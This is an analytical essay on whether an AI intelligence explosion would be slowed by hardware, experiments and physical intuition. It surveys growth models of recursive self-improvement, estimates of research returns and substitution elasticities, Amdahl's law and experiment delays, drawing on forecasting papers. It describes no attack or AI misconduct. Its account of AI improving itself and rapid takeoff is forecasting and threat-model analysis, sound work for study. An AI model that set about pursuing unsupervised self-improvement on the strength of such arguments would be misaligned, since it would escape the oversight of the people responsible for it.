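# Does AI takeoff depend on the physical world? Hardware, experiments and physical intuition

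## The takeoff argument and the objection from the physical world

AI takeoff is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level research ability to ability far beyond it. The main reason people usually give for expecting a takeoff is that building AI is itself research, so an AI that can do research can help build its successor, which can do the same job better. If each round comes faster than the last, many years of progress in AI might happen in one. Many people who expect a takeoff also expect the new systems to then transform medicine, manufacturing, energy and the rest of physical technology.

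Some doubts about AI takeoff concern the physical world. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a chemist still has to wait just as long for a reaction to finish. Chips have to be made in factories, drugs have to be tested in cells and then in patients, and much of what experienced engineers know seems to be manual skill and intuition.

### From Good's premise to the software loop

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. His key premise was that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent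 machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

The premise is hard to dispute, but it only covers design. Someone or something also has to build the better machine and test it, and Good's paragraph leaves out how long that takes. Most of the later dispute about the physical world is about that question.

How much the gap matters depends on how much each round of improvement yields and how long each round lasts. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products, and without them the figure would have been below one. If the neutrons released immediately had reached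 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky warned that he was not arguing by analogy, and used the reactor only to introduce three scenarios for AI: a fizzle when the return on reinvested intelligence is below one, a slow combustion when it is just above one, and an explosion when it is far above one and also comes quickly. But the same gain per round can produce growth a thousand times faster or slower, depending only on how long each round takes.

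In Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, the AI makes its early gains by rewriting its own software or getting hold of more existing computers, "without the need to build new chip factories first". The version that now gets the most attention developed from this scenario. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, asks what would happen if AI improved itself through software alone. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data, code and the management of research.

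In their account, AI systems first reach the level of expert AI researchers, and a company then runs as many copies as its chips allow. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and an AI system uses about 500,000 on a research task that would take a person eight hours. That gives a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty of about ten times in either direction. The leading companies now employ thousands. This workforce finds better algorithms and training methods, which make each artificial researcher more capable or cheaper to run. The same chips can then run a bigger or better workforce, and the cycle repeats. This cycle is the software loop, and a radical acceleration of AI progress driven by it alone is a software-only explosion.

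The figure of 20 million assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's. It also counts only the researchers, who would all need to test their ideas and would have to compete for the same stock of chips to do so.

AI could also improve chips or make more of them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates these two hardware loops from the software loop. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch toolmaker ASML. This leads to better chips, which then run better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also take over the physical work, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories.

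| Loop | Main delay in each round | Forethought's rough odds that the loop alone would accelerate | Room for growth in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model, less for later refinements | 50% | About 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Many months to fit new technology into factories and print chips | 65% | About 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | About 10⁵ times with energy captured on Earth |

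Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. In these estimates, acceleration becomes more likely as the loops become more physical, because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots, while doubling the number of researchers may not double the number of ideas they find. On this account, the physical world delays the start of self-improvement but doesn't make it less likely to accelerate eventually.

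Forethought classes the chip technology loop as virtual work because it consists of thinking and designing, but the same essay gives reasons to expect AI to master it later than software. Specialists pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, which leaves little data to train AI on, and hardware experiments have to happen in the physical world. Physical experience therefore already matters in this loop, even though by definition it includes no manual labour.

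### Four frictions

Chan and colleagues name four frictions that work against the software loop. The most familiar is diminishing returns: researchers make the easy discoveries first, and later ones take more work. Economists have documented this in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where maintaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. Extra researchers also duplicate one another's efforts. Whether a growing AI workforce can make up for the growing difficulty depends on a number called the returns to research effort, or r. Central estimates of r for AI research are above the break-even value of 1, but with wide error bars.

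AI research needs chips and data as well as labour. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips. A fixed stock of chips would probably rule out a software-only explosion if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, but it might not if small experiments can predict what happens at large scale. Chan and colleagues think there is too little evidence to settle this. The supply of internet text is also growing too slowly to sustain even the present pace past 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have got round this shortage by letting models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks of the results. Chan and colleagues expect that method to suit AI research too, since an AI agent can change a training program and soon see whether it runs better. In biology, models may have to rely on feedback that is slower, noisier and more expensive.

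Some tasks may be hard to automate, and a process can only go as fast as the steps that people still do. Other processes take a long time even when automated. In AI research the main one is the training run, which can last three months or more. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how much progress they can make that way.

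Chan and colleagues judge that the loop could overcome all this, and that a software-only explosion is consistent with the evidence. That reading is fair but rather permissive, because on two of the four frictions there is very little evidence that could contradict it. They report no empirical data on which hard-to-automate tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks would constrain progress, and no direct evidence at all on time-consuming processes.

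### The objection and its history

The sceptical argument is that science and engineering in general face the same frictions as AI research, plus a further obstacle wherever the work requires physical intuition, so the case for accelerating self-improvement is weaker than it looks. This combined argument has no obvious author. Its parts have mostly appeared separately, and the point about experiments appeared early.

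The earliest clear statement of this objection may well be *Thinkism*, an undated essay that the technology writer Kevin Kelly posted on his blog, The Technium, some time between 2007 and the start of 2013. Kelly attacked a scenario in which a newly awakened AI cracks protein folding within hours, emails orders to laboratories that synthesise proteins, and two days later receives by courier the parts for a nanotechnology factory. Yudkowsky's explosion scenario ends in almost the same way. Kelly thought this confused intelligence with work, and he coined "thinkism" for the belief that thinking hard enough will solve any problem. Nobody can discover how cells age by reading all the existing papers, he argued, because the papers do not contain the answer: "Thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data." He added that a cell's metabolism runs at its own speed, and that physicists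 a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, in his view, but someone has to check them against the real thing, in real time. Kelly allowed that a superhuman AI would speed science up, perhaps significantly, but he rejected the claim that it would solve such problems "instantly".

Some believers in a takeoff shared this worry. Early in 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg asked a mailing list what would most limit the speed of an intelligence explosion, and one of his seven candidates was the gathering of empirical information. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, which Loosemore (2011) wrote with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, discusses Sandberg's list and has a section on slow experiments. For example, an AI that wanted to move itself to faster hardware would need a laboratory, and adding more workers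 might not speed up some of the work there.

Loosemore's main answer is that research today is short of scientists. Companies complain that good staff are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. It would be an odd coincidence if science had reached the limits of its talent and of experimental speed at the same moment, so cleverer experimenters should find faster experiments, perhaps running a set of tiny tests instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow. He seems right that experiments could be faster, but his argument doesn't show how much faster, and he is arguing for a thousandfold speed-up. When he sums up by imagining a thousand years of science arriving in one, he adds in brackets the assumption that the speed of physical experiments would not become a significant factor, which is the very point in dispute.

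The same objection has come up in later discussions. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Steve Newman doubted takeoff mainly because of computing power, training data and the rising difficulty of research. In the comments on his post, one reader asked how much of making better hardware "can be done in a computer's head". Another replied that AIs could run physical experiments too, starting with artificial organisms that would breed like fruit flies and allow huge numbers of small, quick trials. This may be possible, but it assumes the AIs have already mastered biology, which Kelly argued takes years of slow experiments.

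Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* comes closest to the full claim, though only for robotics. A company can test an automated AI researcher entirely inside a computer, but testing a better algorithm for a robot takes expensive real-world trials. Better simulators would reduce this difference, but work on the robots' software would still face every constraint that automated AI research faces, and the robots' bodies would impose further limits.

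### What physical intuition covers

"Physical intuition" covers three abilities that are worth distinguishing: predicting how objects and materials behave, judging what to try next in an experiment, and manual skill. A chemist developing a battery electrode might have all three. She can tell from the look of a wet coating whether it will crack as it dries. After two failed cells, she suspects moisture and chooses which of forty possible changes to try next. She can also assemble a test cell without wrinkling the thin membrane inside, which her colleague can't do.

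Only manual skill needs a body, and a human technician following the AI's instructions could supply that. An AI in a data centre could in principle acquire the other two abilities, given enough data or a good enough simulator, though much of what the chemist knows may never have been written down. Kelly was writing about a separate obstacle, the time that experiments take. Even a scientist with perfect intuition would have to wait for the cells to grow. But poor intuition makes this obstacle worse, because the total time is the length of each experiment multiplied by the number of rounds, and worse guesses mean more rounds.

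### What the objection does to takeoff

Whether this weakens the case for takeoff depends on what "takeoff" means. If it means a rapid rise in AI capability through the software loop, the physical part of the objection has little force, because the experiments are computer runs and improving a training algorithm does not require a feel for physical materials such as wet coatings. The four frictions already applied to AI research and still do, but finding them in chemistry as well does not make them any stronger in AI research.

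*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues, however, that an AI improving itself in isolation would learn to do well on benchmarks, and that it would become superhuman in other fields only as fast as real-world use supplied the data. If so, a software-only explosion might produce a superb AI researcher that was still a mediocre chemist. Chan and colleagues allow for similar unevenness, noting that AI systems could be superhuman in some sciences but not at handling objects.

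If takeoff means a transformation of physical technology, the objection applies directly. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposed a way to measure takeoff in this sense. She supposes that some time in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the past twenty years or so, those fields will make in each calendar year.

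Cotra describes three views of AI takeoff. On the fast view, automated AI research sets off a software explosion that produces vastly superhuman AI within months. Physical technology hardly changes during that time, but then technologies that would have taken humans centuries arrive in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, progress still feeds on itself and accelerates, but this requires physical automation of everything that goes into AI, including chips and factories. Takeoff is therefore more gradual, with visible signs in the physical economy before AI can do all of a scientist's job, though it still makes the world unrecognisable within years. On the third view, there is no takeoff, and automated science makes research modestly faster or merely keeps it from stagnating. Cotra suspects that most people who worry little about catastrophic risk from AI hold this third view, and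 that the disagreement over takeoff underlies many others, such as whether a six-month lead in AI would amount to a lead of centuries in weapons.

The sceptical claim is a stronger objection to the fast view, which needs ideas to become physical results with very little time or effort, than to the slow view, which already accounts for factories and robots. To rule out takeoff altogether, a sceptic has to show that the physical steps are so slow, or so hard to speed up with intelligence, that an enormous supply of expert thinking would barely change the pace. Chan and colleagues leave this possibility open, writing that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much because experiments, new supply chains and regulation take time.

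Cotra's condition also covers two of the three abilities. If AI can already do all the intellectual work of a materials scientist, then by assumption it can predict how materials behave and judge what to try next. A lack of those two abilities could delay meeting the condition, but it could not slow progress afterwards. After that, only a lack of manual skill and the time spent waiting could slow progress.

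Almost nobody has tried to estimate how long the wait would be for particular technologies. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) splits the popular argument into two claims, that AI will get much better soon after it automates AI research and that extraordinary physical technology will follow within a few years. Epoch AI, a research group that has done empirical work on the first claim, finds it quite plausible. For the second, it could think of only one public analysis of the kind it wants, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that an economy with plentiful robot labour could double in weeks. Even that analysis is mostly about making more of something, which is much easier than inventing it.

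## Growth models of self-improvement, with and without hardware

Most people who study whether self-improvement would speed up or fade use an equation from economics. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe economies in which ideas get harder to find while the number of researchers keeps growing. When the equation is applied to AI, whether the software loop speeds up or fades depends on two numbers. Adding a term for chips or laboratories shows how much a shortage of physical resources would matter.

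### The threshold

Let A be the level of AI software, measured for example by how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. Let R be the amount of research effort. The equation is:

growth rate of A = c × A^(−β) × R^λ

Here c is a constant, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate a research staff of fixed size can achieve. The number λ describes how much a larger staff helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth rate. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1.

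While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, R grows with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. Putting A in place of R gives:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β. Each improvement makes the next one come faster if r is above 1, and progress slows down if r is below 1.

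Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. Better software currently halves the computing power needed for training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, the second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, about 17 months in, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Under the equation, infinitely many doublings would be complete within another two months, so it must stop describing reality some time before then.

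If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, by contrast, r is 0.5. Each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before, and the same nine doublings take almost 20 years.

The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference λ − β. The 17-month figure looks fragile because it uses a λ of 1.40, which, taken literally, means that doubling the research staff makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cap λ at 1 because researchers working in parallel get less done per head. Halving both λ and β leaves r unchanged but lengthens the time to a tenfold acceleration from 17 months to about 32.

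Replacing R with A is also easiest to justify when better software only reduces the compute needed to run AI. If better software instead makes each AI more capable, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, which they call potentially questionable. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* makes the same assumption.

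### Estimates of r

If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, then in the equation the extra effort must exactly offset the extra difficulty. This happens only if r equals the growth rate of software, A, divided by the growth rate of research effort, R. So r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates this ratio for three branches of AI. It uses the number of papers published each year as a stand-in for research effort, and measures output with earlier estimates of how fast training has become more efficient. The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) extend well below 1, in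 one case to 0.38.

Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. Language models depend on residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision, and a count of language papers misses the work that went into it. Including more of academia would probably raise r, since academic research has grown more slowly than the companies have. However, the supply of chips grew rapidly throughout the period, and some software improvements only help when there are more chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more in big training runs than in small ones. Chan and colleagues note that with a fixed stock of chips, r would be lower than estimates based on historical data. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the initial training, and including those would raise r.

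Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring OpenAI's inputs directly. Since late 2022, the company's computing power had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. They gave computing a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending. These figures give an r of about 0.96. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, get an r of 1 from similar data.

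These figures come from years when chips and staff grew together, but in a software-only explosion only the number of AI researchers grows. Ho and Whitfill consider the simplest case, in which a 1% increase in thinking always raises research effort by a third of a percent. Their estimates of r must then be divided by three, which puts all of them below 1. The published range of 1.2 to 1.9 therefore supports an explosion only if AI researchers can make progress largely without extra chips.

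### Adding chips or laboratories

How far thinking can replace chips depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Economists usually write the combination of two inputs like this:

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research effort, L is thinking and K is the input that more thinking cannot supply. L and K both start at 1, so F does too. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so as L grows without limit and K stays fixed, the term containing L shrinks towards zero and F can never exceed 2^(σ/(1−σ)). This ceiling is 2 for σ = 0.5 and 16 for σ = 0.8. Tom Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example with σ at about 0.83, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast.

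| σ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | No ceiling |

The table gives research effort as a multiple of its starting level, with K fixed. When σ is below 1, small differences in σ change the ceiling enormously, though getting near the higher ceilings takes a great deal of thinking.

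A ceiling on research effort rules out an explosion in almost every case. Ideas keep getting harder to find, and effort can't grow enough to compensate, so progress eventually slows. Whitfill and Wu point out one exception, where ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, however, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion.

A σ below 1 doesn't rule out a large acceleration, though. If λ is 1, sixteen times the effort means sixteen times the speed at first, and at that speed, research that would have taken a century would take about six years. Someone who thinks that automated science will barely change the pace of technology needs to show that σ is around 0.5 or lower, not just below 1.

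The ceiling also depends on the weights. The ½ in front of K corresponds to the share of research spending that initially goes to K, provided the money is spent efficiently. For σ = 0.5, the ceiling falls from 2 to 1.5 if laboratories account for two-thirds of the budget, and rises to 10 if they account for a tenth.

K in the formula can be any physical input, such as chips, hours on an electron microscope, batches in a pilot plant or patients in a trial. Whether engineering and science face the same obstacles as AI research then depends on σ and the weight of the physical input in each field. There is no reason to expect these to be the same across fields. A chemist who can simulate most of her candidate molecules can replace far more laboratory time with thinking than a toxicologist who has to dose animals and wait.

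Physical intuition also affects σ. Predicting how materials behave and choosing experiments well both reduce the number of experiments needed, so they replace laboratory time with thinking. An AI that lacked those abilities would face a lower σ in the laboratory, however good it was at programming.

### Measuring σ in AI research

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the spending of AI companies. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more easily a company can replace researchers with computing, the more it should respond by increasing its computing per researcher, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the mix. Their data cover DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

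With computing power taken as it stands, the estimated σ is 2.58, which means that when computing became 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies used about 2.6% more of it per employee. If that is right, thinking can easily replace chips, there is no ceiling, and an explosion depends only on whether r is above 1.

But the companies' largest models kept growing throughout the decade, and results from small models may not hold for large ones. So Whitfill and Wu tried a version in which the input is the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing, which would make sense if researchers were of little use without the experiments. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate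 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments also increases.

Neither number deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no data on each company's research computing. They relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the version with large experiments, this amounts to assuming that the number of experiments a company could run never changed, although the purpose was to see how companies adjusted it. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong" for that reason. A later Epoch AI estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is also very different from the press report's ratio. It puts about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 into experiments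 and only 10% into final training runs.

The two estimates differ because of their assumptions about whether experiments have to grow along with the models. If they don't, better software eases the shortage of chips as well as the shortage of researchers. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments of a given kind, and twice as many artificial researchers, on the same chips. Both inputs grow together, and an explosion again requires only that r be above 1, whatever σ is. If useful experiments have to be as large as the biggest models, better software no longer eases the shortage of chips, because the same improvement also goes into making those models bigger. Learning from smaller tests would help. A company that can predict the behaviour of its largest models from tests a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. But this is a one-off gain unless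 AI keeps getting better at making such predictions.

Most laboratories don't have this escape. A more efficient language model doesn't make an incubator cheaper or a cell divide sooner. AI can still design better instruments or replace some experiments with simulations, but someone has to develop these for each field, whereas in AI research, experiments come to need less compute partly as a by-product of the research itself. This is a reason to expect physical science to accelerate less than AI research, even if σ is the same in both.

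### Automating software and hardware together

All of these calculations hold the stock of chips fixed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, instead model a network of research sectors in which better software speeds up hardware research and better hardware speeds up software research. In a second feedback loop, higher economic output pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is strong enough alone.

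For example, suppose that 1% better software lets software research produce 0.6% more improvement per month and chip research 0.5% more, and that 1% better chips let chip research produce 0.6% more and software research 0.5% more. To keep growing at the same rate, a technology that is 1% better needs 1% more improvement per month. Better software alone gives software research only 0.6% more, so software's growth slows, and the same is true of chips. But if both get 1% better, each gets 1.1% more improvement per month (0.6% + 0.5%), so growth speeds up. In a larger network of technologies, growth speeds up when the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects is above 1.

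Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5% of research in other sectors automated, growth accelerated towards infinity within six years. Tasks that AI could not yet do slowed this acceleration but did not prevent it, as long as automation advanced fast enough.

This is a problem for the sceptical argument, which treats hardware as one more obstacle. A shortage of chips slows the software loop, but automated hardware research would also relieve the shortage, and on this model even a modest amount of it has a large effect. That result requires automation to advance fast enough, which is uncertain in chip research because the field relies on apprenticeship and physical experiments. Such a table also shows how strong each effect is but not how long it takes, so a factory that takes three years to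 build can have the same elasticity as one that takes three months.

### How strong is the loop today?

Most of these models concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop can already sustain itself, meaning that AI progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or chips. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Since they put the return to research effort at about 1, the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points double effective research, which requires each point to add about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

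Cunningham and colleagues had to rely on a survey for the actual figure. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. Even if the whole gain is real, which they doubt, productivity rose by about 9% per point, and the loop would have a little over half the strength it needs.

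The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is much wider. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he cites the same model but concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He argues that impressive benchmark results bring sharply diminishing returns in real research, that keeping up the current pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

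In Cunningham and colleagues' version of the model, a gap that wide would mean that each point adds only 1.5% to 3%. Over 16 points, AI would have made research 30% to 60% more productive, instead of four times as productive. That smaller gain is quite believable. Technical workers surveyed by the evaluation group METR in 2026 put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, and such self-reports may well be too high. Engineering is also only part of research, so even a large gain for engineers raises total output by less. Someone who doubts the fourfold figure therefore has good reason to reach a conclusion close to Naam's.

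Naam's broader conclusion, about whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away, is harder to support, because today's data come from a period when people still do much of the research. The value of an extra point is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues read the same calculation as a sign that newer systems are approaching the threshold. There has already been some acceleration. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) reports METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic had made two years' worth of benchmark gains in one. A company can speed up in this way while its self-improvement loop is still too weak to sustain itself, because it is also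 adding chips and staff.

Naam says he could be wrong, and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, called himself agnostic because the case rests on so many assumptions. He wondered how much the dispute matters in practice, because he expects AI to be superhuman at nearly everything soon, even without an explosion. By November, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), he had grown more sceptical that people worried about AI safety were having the right discussion.

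A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it, because AI might speed up only some parts of the work. If training a model involves two equally expensive steps and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations growth spurts. Eventually r has to drop below 1 anyway, as software approaches its physical limits.

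### What the equations leave out

Jones's equation has described economies well when research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply the number of researchers many times within a few years, and nobody has tested the equation under similar conditions. It sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies that an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress instantly. Ho and Whitfill object that researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and that some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version that prevents such instant progress, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

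Leaving out waiting time matters even for the software loop. In Chan and colleagues' worked case, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, while today's training runs take three months, so the schedule would hold only if runs became much shorter or the gains didn't require a new one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the time per loop rapidly approaches zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. A software loop with a minimum time per round might grow this way and still transform AI within a few years. The minimum is likely to be much longer for loops that include laboratories or factories.

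The elasticity σ doesn't capture this delay well either. Buying ten times as many incubators raises K tenfold, but each culture still takes as long to grow. The extra capacity helps if the experiments are independent, but hardly helps if each depends on the result of the one before.

Another simplification is to describe all of AI's abilities with a single number. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. Greater efficiency is like adding artificial researchers without teaching them anything new, so even a millionfold gain might not enable AI to do the tasks that need hands or laboratory experience.

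Cunningham and colleagues similarly separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Their condition for software to accelerate includes only the narrow abilities. Whether the broad ones also accelerate depends on how much each software improvement keeps helping with them, and that help could shrink if progress there depends on scarce data. They think it plausible that AI will solve old puzzles in mathematics and make breakthroughs in computational chemistry while progress in messier fields stays slow.

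## How far faster thinking can speed up experimental work

The growth equations leave out serial delay, the waiting time that more or faster thinkers can't shorten because each step depends on the result of the one before. Serial delay matters more when it takes up more of a project's time and when better thinking can't reduce the number of steps.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same arithmetic works for research. If experiments take up a share s of a project's time, and everything else becomes S times as fast, then:

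overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/S)

As thinking gets faster, the term with S shrinks toward zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. If half of the time goes to experiments that do not speed up, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only twice as fast. If experiments take 30% of the time, the limit is about 3.3 times as fast. Most of the gain comes from the first increases in thinking speed. When experiments take half of the time, thinking ten times as fast makes the project 1.8 times as fast, and infinitely fast thinking raises that only to 2.

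With an equal split, this curve is the same as the one for research effort at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which also has a ceiling of 2. So to defend the view that automated science would barely change the pace of technology, one only has to assume that scientists would keep running the same experiments, one after another, and that each would take as long as it does now.

Duraisamy, a turbulence researcher, applies Amdahl's law to whole fields in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. He guesses that AI could speed up about 90% of the work in pure mathematics, for an overall gain of up to 10 times. For commercial aviation he guesses 30%, which caps the gain at about 1.4 times, because companies also have to build prototypes, run thousands of hours of tests, convince regulators and replace their fleets. Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic and allows that the shares could change as AI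 improves, yet he rules out a tenfold speed-up in aviation under any circumstances. Amdahl's law doesn't justify that much confidence, because it takes the size of the other 70% of the work as given. Still, a tenfold speed-up would require that work to shrink sevenfold, which seems very unlikely under today's certification rules.

### The cost of slow feedback

Suppose a problem takes 1,000 trials, and a researcher has to see each result before choosing the next trial. Even if choosing takes no time at all, the trials take this long:

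| Time per trial | 1,000 trials in sequence |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes |
| 1 minute | 17 hours |
| 1 day | 2.7 years |
| 2 weeks | 38 years |
| 3 months | 250 years |

A much faster AI would greatly speed up experiments that take a minute per trial, because a human researcher needs longer than that to think about each result. But it would save very little time if each trial took two weeks, because the researcher can think while she waits.

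Quinn (2026) argues in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics* that people who disagree about takeoff often disagree, without noticing, about this bandwidth, which is roughly how fast a system can act on the world and observe what happens. A programmer's build command processes a lot of code and returns detailed error messages within milliseconds. Paying a contractor to order a protein from a synthesis laboratory is far slower. The feedback may also be poorer, since a failed synthesis may show only that no usable protein came out, while a compiler usually reports the faulty line.

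In the most extreme takeoff scenarios, only seconds separate the first general AI from self-replicating nanomachines. Quinn points out that such an AI would have to get nanotechnology right at the first attempt, without first passing through a stage where it needed a lot of trial and error. If each trial took two weeks, 1,000 trials in a row would take about 38 years. Quinn also complains that the philosophy of science has no good measure of how complex different fields are, so nobody can say how many trials nanotechnology should take.

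Some delays have little to do with science. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, the programmer George Hotz (geohot, 2026) describes what goes wrong at his company, comma, which sells a device about as complex as a mobile phone. Suppliers send the wrong part, a chip warps in the soldering oven, or something fails at random after twenty minutes. He considers these problems manageable, but says human speed generally isn't what limits them. His examples include a three-week boat from China and the three months it takes to make a chip. Air freight can replace the boat at a higher price, but spending more probably does much less to shorten the three months in the chip factory.

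### Ways to shorten the wait

Amdahl's law holds the number of experiments fixed, but a better researcher needs fewer of them. Suppose again that half of a project's time goes to experiments, and that choosing them better cuts the number of rounds to a fifth. Experiments then take 10% of the project's original time, so the maximum overall speedup rises from 2 times to 10 times.

A fivefold cut in the number of experiments is plausible. Suppose one of forty possible faults is ruining a chemist's battery cells. If she checks them one at a time, she needs about 20 tests on average. If she knows enough about batteries to dismiss thirty of them, and can design each test to check half of the remaining suspects, four tests are enough. The number of tests can only fall so far, because four yes-or-no results can distinguish at most sixteen possibilities. She also has to be right about the thirty she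 dismissed, which depends on the kind of physical intuition that sceptics doubt AI will have.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, argues that if experiments became the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the most useful ones and analysing the results. That would help most in fields where scientists now run badly planned experiments or barely look at their data, and much less where they already use their data well.

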